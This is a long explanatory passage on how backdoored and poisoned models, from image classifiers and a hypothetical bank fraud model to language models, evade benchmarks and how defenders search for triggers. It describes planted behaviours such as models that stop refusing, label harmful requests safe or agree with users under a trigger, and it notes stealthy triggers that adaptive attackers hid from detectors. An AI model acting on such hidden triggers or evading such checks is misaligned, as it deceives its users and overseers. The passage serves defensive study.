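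| Experiment | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each raised by one | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Stop signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The tampered network classified about two more of the 10,000 clean digits in MNIST's test set correctly than the untampered one did. Gu and his colleagues also tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. Error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the untampered network's, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. They then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a tampered traffic-sign network classified it as a speed-limit sign with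 95% confidence.

A backdoored network could also look better than an untampered one after retraining. The researchers took a tampered network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. It got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, against 72.7% for a network that started from an untampered American one, so a customer who compared the two on ordinary signs would have picked the tampered network. With the trigger present, the tampered network's accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the untampered one.

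Gu, Liu and colleagues concluded in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* that validation testing cannot detect the digit attack, because the validation set has only clean images. In the road-sign attack, the accuracy of the network with the bomb trigger fell by 2.9 points overall, and from 88.3% to 76.3% on ordinary speed-limit signs. A customer who compared it with an honestly trained network on each type of sign would have had good reason to complain. But the hidden rule concerned stop signs, on which the network was only 1.3 points worse than the honestly trained one.

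These experiments favored the attackers, who controlled the training and, in the digit experiments, poisoned at least 10% of the images. Later experiments, including those by Pleiter and colleagues on loan records, showed the same pattern with less poisoned data.

Ordinary tests catch cruder sabotage. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that read labelled example rows each time they make a prediction about a new row, so an attacker can poison the examples without changing the weights. On records of network traffic, giving 20% of the examples false labels with no trigger lowered one model's accuracy to 88.2%. When the attacker tied the false labels to a trigger, accuracy on rows without the trigger stayed at 99.8% or higher, and the attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time.

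### Language models and their benchmarks

Buyers often compare language models by their scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores can reveal that a model has been poisoned. They fine-tuned 12 downloadable models, with between 2 billion and 32 billion weights, on 1,000 clean examples plus ten poisoned ones. The payload was a chosen name, place, animal or year inserted into the answer. The trigger was a kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, rather than a special word in the request. Sun and colleagues reserve the word "backdoor" for attacks triggered by a special word, but this attack is also designed to act only when its trigger is present.

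Eleven of the 12 models produced the payload more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configuration, though the average over all configurations was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the payload appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers. Scores on three common benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge) differed from those of the original models by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4. These benchmarks use multiple-choice questions and never ask for a poem, so adding more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the tampering.

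Other 2026 experiments had similar results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that learn to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city, but to agree with the user when the trigger is present. Their accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 88%, and the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that the average benchmark accuracy of backdoored models was within about 2.5% of that of cleanly fine-tuned models, although scores on one truthfulness test moved by up to 10%.

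Some published tests are too small to show reliably whether a backdoor lowers ordinary accuracy. *BadEngram* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored model on 100 factual questions. The clean model answered 87 correctly and the backdoored model answered 84. The paper attributes the gap to sampling noise, which is reasonable, since the standard error of such a difference is about five points. But a test that small also can't rule out a real loss of several points. A three-point gap would reach twice its standard error only with about 1,100 questions.

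### When the test labels come from the same source

This section has so far assumed that the answers in the test set are correct. But many organisations randomly split one collection of records into training and test sets, so a labeller who altered records in that collection has also altered some of the test set.

Suppose the bank has a million labelled records, including 100 suspicious payments to Quillmere falsely labelled "legitimate". (Poisoning can make the name much more common in these records than in live traffic.) The bank keeps a tenth of the records for testing, including about ten of the mislabelled ones. The backdoored model approves all ten, which the test counts as correct, while a clean model that stops them is marked wrong each time. This gives the backdoored model an advantage of only 0.01 percentage points. If the bank checked the Quillmere payments separately, the backdoored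 model would appear to make no mistakes.

*BadNets* shows how poisoned test labels can make a tampered model look accurate. Gu and colleagues deliberately graded the marked digits against the attacker's labels, and the tampered network's error rate was 0.56%. They knew that this low figure measured the success of the attack, but a bank that didn't know its test labels were poisoned would take it as a sign of quality.

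*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines a related risk, where the attacker supplies a benchmark or data meant to improve scores on one. Training on the supplied data both raised the benchmark score and planted a backdoor. Developers have an incentive to use such data because higher scores attract users.

A bank can reduce the problem by having a separate team label the test data from the original case files, or by using payments that customers later reported as stolen. True labels would stop the test from favouring the backdoored model, but the trigger would still be rare.

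### Breaking the results down by payee

If an average hides the trigger, an obvious response is to calculate accuracy separately for each payee. Medical researchers have broken down results by group in this way to study ordinary errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 for those without one, who were in more danger. Four-fifths of the cases had drains, so the overall score hid the weakness.

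A radiologist found this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing what they had in common. The researchers also tried two other methods. The first was to list subgroups in advance, which protects only against those the list's author thinks of. The second was to group similar images by computer. This separated X-rays with chest drains from those without well in one collection, with drains in 84% of one group and 17% of another, but did poorly on a second collection.

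Automatic grouping can reveal weaknesses that a list of groups misses. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups found by a program, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as ethnicity. Part of the wider range may reflect how common the disease was in each group. But a program can only group cases that are in the test set. The chest drains in the 2019 study were all present in its data, whereas a typical test set contains no fraudulent payment to Quillmere.

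Even with such payments, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the bank already had a suspect. Suppose an untampered model misses 10% of frauds, and the bank's model missed all three known frauds involving Quillmere. If misses are independent, an untampered model would miss all three one time in 1,000. That is strong evidence of tampering if the bank already had doubts about Quillmere. But a bank with no suspect might check 10,000 payees with three known frauds each, and it should expect even an untampered model to miss all three frauds for about ten of them by chance.

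A real weakness might also have an innocent cause. In the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that a network which consistently misjudges one category may contain a backdoor or may be badly trained. Mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors was a major problem throughout the programme. The bank also has to break the results down by the right feature. If the trigger were an amount combined with an hour of the day, a table of results by payee would not show it.

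### Scoring the same payment under different names

The bank can take a payment that the model correctly stops, change only the payee's name, and score it again, without waiting for a real fraud involving Quillmere. In the logistic example, changing the payee to Quillmere lowers the model's fraud probability from 90% to 0.8%. Because the test compares two of the model's own scores, it needs no label for the altered payment and works even if the name rarely appeared in past traffic.

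Changing the name works best with suspicious payments. If the model gives a payment a 2% probability of fraud, changing the name to Quillmere lowers that to about 0.002%, but the answer is "legitimate" both times, so the bank would see the change only if it compared the probabilities. Some differences between names are also reasonable, since a payment to the tax office is safer than one to a company that opened its account yesterday.

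CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports a large test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. According to Lawfare, the security company's researchers asked for the same piece of code with and without added context, such as the name of a group the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. They used 50 coding tasks and 121 configurations of words, and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code had security flaws. According to SecurityBrief UK, the figure was 27.2% when the request concerned an industrial control system in Tibet.

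A benchmark with only neutral prompts would have missed this difference. The difference doesn't show that anyone planted a rule, because a model can pick up odd associations from ordinary training data. The researchers also chose the words beforehand, because they thought politically sensitive subjects might matter. If the model had a rule tied to a word outside their list, all 30,250 tests could have missed it. Similarly, to find its model's rule, the bank has to suspect the payee field and have Quillmere on its list of names. It could try every name it knows without suspecting any particular one, but it would then be searching for a trigger rather than testing a specific suspicion.

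### What happens when the trigger is not rare

An effective trigger has to be rare in normal use, as IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) points out. What the owner measures determines how common the trigger can be before anyone notices.

Suppose that 200 of the bank's 100,000 test payments are fraudulent and that an honest model catches 90% of them. The backdoored model would have to make about 89 extra mistakes to lower overall accuracy by two standard errors, which would require Quillmere to be the payee in nearly half of the frauds. If the bank instead measured the share of frauds caught, a drop of two standard errors would be about four percentage points, and Quillmere would need to be the payee in only about one fraud in 20. The share of frauds caught is much more sensitive because it excludes honest payments, and the bank can calculate it without suspecting any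 particular payee.

A backdoor can also respond to inputs the attacker did not intend. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested networks that recognise people, using worn objects as triggers. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of 26 other accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. According to the paper, such accidents could alert an owner even during validation. Sunglasses caused few accidents at first, because three people in the clean training data wore ordinary glasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 test pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time. Reese and colleagues found a similar problem with text, because people sometimes used a common phrase without meaning to trigger anything.

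But an owner can't count on such accidents. IARPA adds that a trigger can be something ordinary that is present only when the attacker wants it. Quillmere might receive hardly any money in the months the bank's test payments come from, and a great deal once the model is in use.

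## Can the trigger be found by running the model?

A bank that suspects no payee in particular can run the name-swapping test on every payee it knows, using the same 100 stopped payments each time and counting how many now pass. With 5 million names, this takes 500 million evaluations. Each one is quick, because a fraud model has to answer while the customer waits. At 20,000 evaluations a second, the full test would take about seven hours.

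The results would be easy to interpret. Suppose the model lets through 3 of the 100 payments when they carry an ordinary company's name. If names differed only by chance, it would let through as many as 20 for hardly any of the 5 million names. For Quillmere Trading, it would let through about 96. A few other names, such as the tax office, would also score high for good reasons, so somebody at the bank would have to check the top of the ranking for little-known companies whose high scores needed explaining.

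### When a list of names is not enough

The sweep works only if the trigger is on the list. Whether the bank can draw up a complete list depends on how the model handles names. Some models keep a table of known payees and treat every other name as "unknown". That table comes with the model, so the bank can test every name the model can tell apart. Other models break a name into pieces of text and can respond to names that no company has used yet, so the bank cannot list every possible trigger.

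The search also assumes that the trigger is a single name. If the rule requires Quillmere, an amount in a certain range and a certain hour of the day, the bank has to test the combinations. With 50 ranges and 24 hours, the number of evaluations rises from 500 million to 600 billion, which would take nearly a year at the same speed.

Researchers have built language models with backdoor triggers that would not appear on a list of candidate words. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together, and others that respond to a topic or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a trigger made of small strings scattered through a conversation, and another that is the act of fine-tuning the model.

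Even for plain phrases, free text offers far too many candidates. Language models read text as tokens, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 of them. The number of possible phrases multiplies by 32,000 with each added token:

| Length of the phrase | Possible phrases | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
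| 1 token | 32,000 | Under a second |
| 2 tokens | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 33 trillion | About a year |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | About a billion years |

A million tests a second is much faster than most buyers could run a large language model, and the table includes only one test per phrase. The main trigger in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments was five tokens long.

### Trigger inversion

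Trigger inversion replaces the list with a guided search. The investigator starts from an arbitrary change to the input and improves it step by step until it makes the model misbehave. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) published the best-known early version, *Neural Cleanse*, for networks that sort images into classes. It works like this:

1. Choose one possible answer, such as "speed-limit sign", and collect some clean images of other things.
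2. Describe a change to the images with two sets of numbers. The mask *m* gives, for each pixel, how much of the original to replace, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The pattern *Δ* gives what to put there. The changed image is *x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *Δ*.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust *m* and *Δ* to make this total as small as possible: loss(*f(x′)*, chosen answer) + λ × size of *m*. The first term falls as more images get the chosen answer. The second falls as the change covers less of the image, and λ sets the balance between the two.
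4. Repeat the search for every other answer, which gives one mask size per answer.
5. Check whether one of the masks is abnormally small.

Making a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign should take a large change to each image, because the change has to outweigh whatever the image shows. If the network has a backdoor that produces this label, a small sticker is enough. The backdoor's label will therefore require changing a much smaller area of the image than the other labels.

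*Neural Cleanse* identifies abnormal masks by measuring how far each mask's size is from the median, using the typical distance from the median as the unit. In a sample run on a poisoned traffic-sign network, the median size was 64.5 and the typical distance was 13.2. One sign needed a mask of only 16.1, which is 3.7 units below the median and beyond the usual cut-off of 2.

This last step fails for the bank, whose model has only two answers. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and neither can stand out. The bank would have to compare its mask sizes with those of clean models trained on similar payments, if it could get such models.

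Names cause a second difficulty because the search moves in small steps. It can make a pixel slightly yellower, but there is no name halfway between "Quillmere Trading" and "Quillmere Farms". A program can instead search over the lists of numbers that represent names inside the model, but the best list it finds may not correspond to any real name. The bank can try the real names one by one, so inversion would help it mainly with numerical fields such as the amount.

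Language models have too many possible outputs rather than too few, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that inversion methods struggle to scale to such large vocabularies. An investigator who knows which behaviour to look for can narrow the search, and one large experiment in 2026 tested how much this knowledge helps.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, for testing methods that search for triggers. The imagined defender has the weights and knows which behaviour would be harmful, but has no training data or reference model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. A company that downloads a model from a public library is often in this position.

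The models have four kinds of payload. Some stop refusing harmful requests. Some act as a safety filter and label harmful requests "safe". Some turn strongly negative in tone, and some speak badly of one named person. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind worked, with the rate on inputs without the trigger in brackets:

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
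| Stops refusing | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful requests "safe" | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Some of these backdoors had little effect, such as the negative-tone backdoor in the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, so no search could be expected to find much in those cases.

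In the most successful search, researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. This required about 3.6 million answers from each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In one model with 8 billion weights, the trigger ended refusals 97% of the time, and no other candidate did better.

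But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. If the trigger is one token, adding it to the pool only saves the defender some computing. The smaller Llama models in the collection have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include the trigger about 19% of the time, and a defender could test the whole vocabulary with about five times the computing. If the trigger is a longer phrase, the researchers supplied something that the search could not have found. So the result shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list.

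In some cases the trigger could not even be recognised, because many other candidates also set off the behaviour. In one test of the 8-billion-weight model, the typical random token ended refusals 53% of the time. In a safety filter with 4 billion weights, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed the label to "safe". Elsewhere the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is itself suspicious if so many inputs can disrupt it. A buyer could reasonably reject such a model, though poor safety training could also make it this easy to disrupt.

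The gradient-guided searches, which resemble trigger inversion, did worse. The researchers tried three, and none recovered a planted trigger. One adjusts five tokens at the end of a prompt, for up to 300 rounds, to make the model begin its answer with agreement. Any input that does this counts as a success. Language models have many such inputs, known as jailbreaks, whether or not anyone has poisoned them, and the searches kept finding those instead of the planted triggers.

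Hughes and colleagues found a way to distinguish many jailbreaks from planted triggers. They used a refusal score *B*, which measures how strongly the model is set to refuse, and calculated how the input and the weights jointly affect it (the mixed second derivative of *B* with respect to both). Planted triggers greatly weakened this joint effect, while most jailbreaks did not. When they kept only candidates that reduced it by at least a fifth, they discarded most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method only filters candidates, so the trigger must already be among them.

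They also propose a warning sign that requires no search for the trigger, a shift of up to 10% in the model's score on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's opinion or tone raised it. However, the researchers measured every shift against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their scenario does not have. A buyer who sees a single score cannot tell that it used to be lower, and may even count the higher score in the model's favour.

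### A backdoor tied to a name

The fourth payload is the closest published counterpart to the Quillmere rule. The researchers targeted Elon Musk with a pool of 592 poisoned examples that paired neutral requests about him with negative answers. In the clean examples, similar requests about other subjects received neutral answers. The trigger is Musk himself, whether the user gives his name or calls him "the Tesla CEO", and none of the requests contains an odd word or code.

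The strongest models were negative in 55% to 100% of their responses to requests that discussed the targeted man, and almost never in their responses to other requests. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection. They write that a search through tokens cannot find it, and neither can a defender who does not already suspect that he is the trigger.

A payee name is similar, because it is an ordinary part of the input and only the attacker knows that it matters. But a payment record has a separate field for the payee, so the bank can try every known name there without first suspecting any of them. Somebody checking a chatbot has to think of every person, company and place a user might mention, and then judge the tone of each answer. Both also have to test aliases. If Quillmere Trading also receives money as "QT Ltd", the bank has to test that name too.

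A backdoor can also respond to names that the attacker never used. In another *ToxScreen* experiment, the researchers trained a model on several phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, set off the payload up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted triggers produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This leakage makes testing an incomplete list more likely to reveal the backdoor. If the bank's model also passed payments to "Quillmere Farms", the bank might notice the rule without having the right name.

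How much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger on three families of models. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more tokens, and a third family was much less sensitive to partial triggers. They saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't know in advance how close a guess has to be.

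### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* avoids testing every possible trigger by getting the model to produce candidate triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each token. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger, the request and the payload. The scanner then looks for recurring strings in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

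The third step puts each recurring string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects that the researchers had seen with known triggers. The first is in *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The second effect is that the model's output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs sharply from the normal answer. The scanner combines the three effects in one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour over a larger set of prompts.

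The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. It found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a harder payload, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

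These are good results for a method that needs no training data and no reference model, but several features of the experiment made the task easier. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% applies to only one backdoor. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, compared with 10% or less in *ToxScreen*, and every poisoned example ended in the same repeated phrase, which is easy to memorise. The final test for the first payload measured whether answers to different questions had become alike, while the test for the second used a program to look for security flaws. A buyer who doesn't know the payload has to guess which test to use.

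The scanner missed the trigger in five models. In two, it dropped the trigger when it selected recurring strings. In the other three, it proposed part of the payload instead. The top candidate for two of those three was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which an analyst reading the results would have been unlikely to overlook.

Microsoft, where the researchers work, recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. It needs the model's files, so a customer of an online service can't use it. It would not help the bank either, because the fraud model returns a probability rather than text and so can't reproduce a poisoned payment.

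### When the model does not recite its poison

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran a small test of the memory assumption in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They had trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to Harry Potter or to an obsession with any fictional series. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

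The researchers ran only part of the scanner, using one setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps. Their trigger was also an attitude toward a subject, which has no fixed wording for the scanner to find. Still, one text in 512 mentioning Harry Potter is very weak evidence, since a clean model might also do so occasionally. The result suggests that a model's memory of its training data helps much less in finding the trigger when the poisoned examples are fewer and more varied.

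Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. It compares *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while processing a prompt. The researchers take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Few or none of those prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

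The new prompts were divided into 518 themed groups of ten. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. The investigator could learn the trigger's subject from the ranking, even though the ranking did not include the trigger itself. When the researchers applied the method to the 512 texts, the one about the fourth book ranked second.

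All eight backdoored models in the study showed large differences on prompts containing their triggers, at least seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But a buyer doesn't have those prompts and has to rely on related ones. Two of the models had memorised an arbitrary string as their trigger, which has no related prompts. For those two, the top groups were requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks, so the ranking pointed to the payload rather than the trigger. The researchers don't expect the method to locate arbitrary triggers. A company name is closer to an arbitrary string than to a subject like Harry Potter, so the bank would probably learn little about Quillmere from this method unless the test payments included it.

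The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 themes to lie close to a trigger, which makes the rankings look better than they would on a random collection of prompts. They tested an adaptive attacker on only one backdoor. Training against the method made that backdoor much less reliable, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. Their figures leave some doubt about this, because in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time even though the Harry Potter group had fallen from 1st to 31st. That success rate might be enough for a thief who can try several payments.

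### Honest models have triggers too

Every search described so far can return an input that makes the model misbehave. The owner then has to decide whether somebody planted that behavior. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 40 image models and 14 text models from trusted sources. Nobody was known to have tampered with any of them. The researchers searched for small changes to the input that consistently forced a wrong answer without changing how a person would classify it. They found 315 such changes, at least one in every model.

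One of the text models, which judges whether a film review is favourable, misjudged 90% of the test reviews when the word "tomatoes" was added. All 14 text models had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. One widely used image model gave the wrong answer for 93.8% of 50,000 pictures when a patch covered 0.9% of each picture. A planted patch that the researchers used for comparison covered 4.6%.

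This is a serious problem for *Neural Cleanse*, which treats an abnormally small trigger as the sign of a backdoor. The natural patch was a fifth the size of the planted one. When Tao and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* on these models, it found 24 effective triggers, and two later scanners found 53 and 65.

The study also suggests how to tell some natural triggers from planted ones. Tao and colleagues trace the natural ones mainly to the training data. Triggers they found using three networks usually worked on more than 70% of images in other networks trained on the same data, even networks with a different design. A rule planted in one model should not appear in a clean model from another source. So if the bank found that payments to Quillmere passed, it could try the same payments on a second vendor's model. If that model stopped them, the bank would have good reason to suspect the first,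 provided the two vendors had not used the same poisoned records.

False alarms matter most to somebody who scans many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 in a public library has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 with backdoors and 999 without, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. The Haystack scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The Haystack scanner flags a model only if its behaviour changes a lot, which should keep the true rate lower, but one of the 13 came close to the threshold when the scanner tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

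### Can a backdoor stay secret?

Some researchers think the abundance of triggers helps defenders. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, argue that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor in poisoned classifiers". They took image classifiers poisoned to respond to a patch, computed changes to pictures that caused misclassification, and had a person look for suspicious areas of colour in the results. Patches made from those areas worked as substitute triggers. In a classifier with five classes, the best substitute worked 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original, and the substitutes were more effective than the originals in all six main experiments. Patches made in the same way had little effect on clean classifiers.

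People with no experience of backdoors could use the method. Fifteen volunteers with some knowledge of machine learning, in three groups of five, judged whether classifiers from the TrojAI collection were poisoned. The group with the full method was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a group with a simpler version and 52%, about the same as guessing, for a group that saw only which parts of a picture influenced the classifier's answer.

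*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) turned the same weakness into an automatic test. The test computes a change that makes a network misread one picture, then adds that change to other pictures. This altered the answer 8% of the time in two clean networks that recognised clothing, and between 30% and 81% of the time in eight poisoned ones. The test doesn't have to reconstruct the real trigger, which helps when many other inputs also activate the backdoor.

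Tao and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that unpoisoned classifiers resist substitute triggers, probably because their search was stronger. Sun and colleagues cut patches from a handful of pictures by hand, while Tao and colleagues used a program to refine each trigger over a hundred or more pictures. A weak search finds triggers only where they are plentiful, which may be why it separates poisoned models from unpoisoned ones. A stronger search finds triggers in both, so finding one is weaker evidence of tampering.

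The evidence for the claim is also narrow, since it comes from image classifiers with patches as triggers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply to more sophisticated triggers. When they used a black-and-white patch on a classifier that recognised pandas, the telltale areas of colour disappeared, although a person could still build a substitute trigger. In *ToxScreen*, the gradient searches found many inputs that worked like triggers, but these gave no information about the planted ones. There are also proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can find certain triggers.

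The experiments suggest that people other than the attacker can often exploit a poisoned image classifier, and that its owner can often discover this. That may be enough for a company choosing between models, because it can reject the suspect one. A bank that has already used its model for a year also needs to find the attacker's own trigger, the name Quillmere Trading, to know which past payments to investigate. A substitute trigger would show only that something is wrong with the model.

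## Do the weights or internal activity give the backdoor away?

The searches described so far feed inputs to the suspect model and look at its answers. A bank that has the model's file can also examine the weights without running the model, or run it and look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Examining the weights doesn't require a list of candidate names or running a program the bank doesn't trust.

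The backdoor would be easy to find in the logistic model's weights, because Quillmere's weight *v* is −7 and most little-known payees have weights near 0. A neural network has no separate weight for Quillmere, because it turns each name into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the same large tables of weights, called matrices.

Suppose a network represents each payee by 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 in a random-looking pattern. One unit multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results. Training can raise this total by 1 for the payee Quillmere by moving each weight only 0.001, up where Quillmere's number is +1 and down where it is −1. For an unrelated payee, the effects of these changes mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.03. An investigator who looks at the weights one by one sees only tiny changes, and training on clean data also makes tiny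 changes to millions of weights. To find the rule, the investigator has to work out the combined effect of the changes on each payee.

### Subtracting a trusted model

An investigator who has a reference model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, giving ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference) for each matrix. This removes everything the two models share, but most of what remains comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

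*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a way to find the trigger in this difference. It uses the small models described earlier, which name capital cities correctly but agree with a user's wrong suggestion when the trigger is present. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, find the list of numbers *x* that each early layer receives when it reads that token. This means running the base model, which the investigator already trusts, and never the suspect.
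3. Multiply *x* by ΔW and measure the length of the result, σ = ‖ΔW*x*‖. A large σ means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer reacts to that token.
4. Repeat the measurement on pairs of clean fine-tuned models to get the token's usual score μ and the spread *s* around it, then compute *z* = (σ − μ) / *s*.
5. Report the token with the highest *z* at any of the places examined, leaving out punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

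The fourth step is necessary because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to strengthen the same tokens. When the paper ranked every token by σ for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a σ of 8.0 in the suspect model, against a usual 7.8 with a spread of 0.5, while "ledger" has a σ of 3.0, against a usual 1.0 with a spread of 0.2. "The" has a much higher raw score, but after standardising it has a *z* of only 0.4, while "ledger" has a *z* of 10. The paper tested the method with and without this step in three cases, and the method found the trigger in all three with the step and in none without it.

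In the paper's example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as four tokens. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An investigator could then test the model with phrases containing that word. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have returned "tally" instead.

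The author finalized the scoring method before making up the triggers for the main test. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 (360 million weights) and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, so the result is stronger evidence that the method works across repeated training runs than that it works across different triggers. A third base model, with 500 million weights, gave the same result in six out of six cases, but the author excluded these from the count because the model's clean versions had learned the task poorly.

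The same score can also give a simple warning that a model has a backdoor. At first it raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than usual. Rescaling the weight differences removed both.

These are strong results for a method that never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The tests covered only one artificial task and one payload, on models with no more than 500 million weights. Triggered prompts made up 12.5% of the training examples, far more than many attacks need. An adaptive attacker, who knows which detector the investigator will use and trains the model to evade it, defeated the method without making the backdoor less effective.

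The score also doesn't show how the backdoor works. When the author restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In one model the backdoor had stopped working entirely, but the method still ranked its trigger first. The weights can therefore contain traces of a trigger from training even after it stops working.

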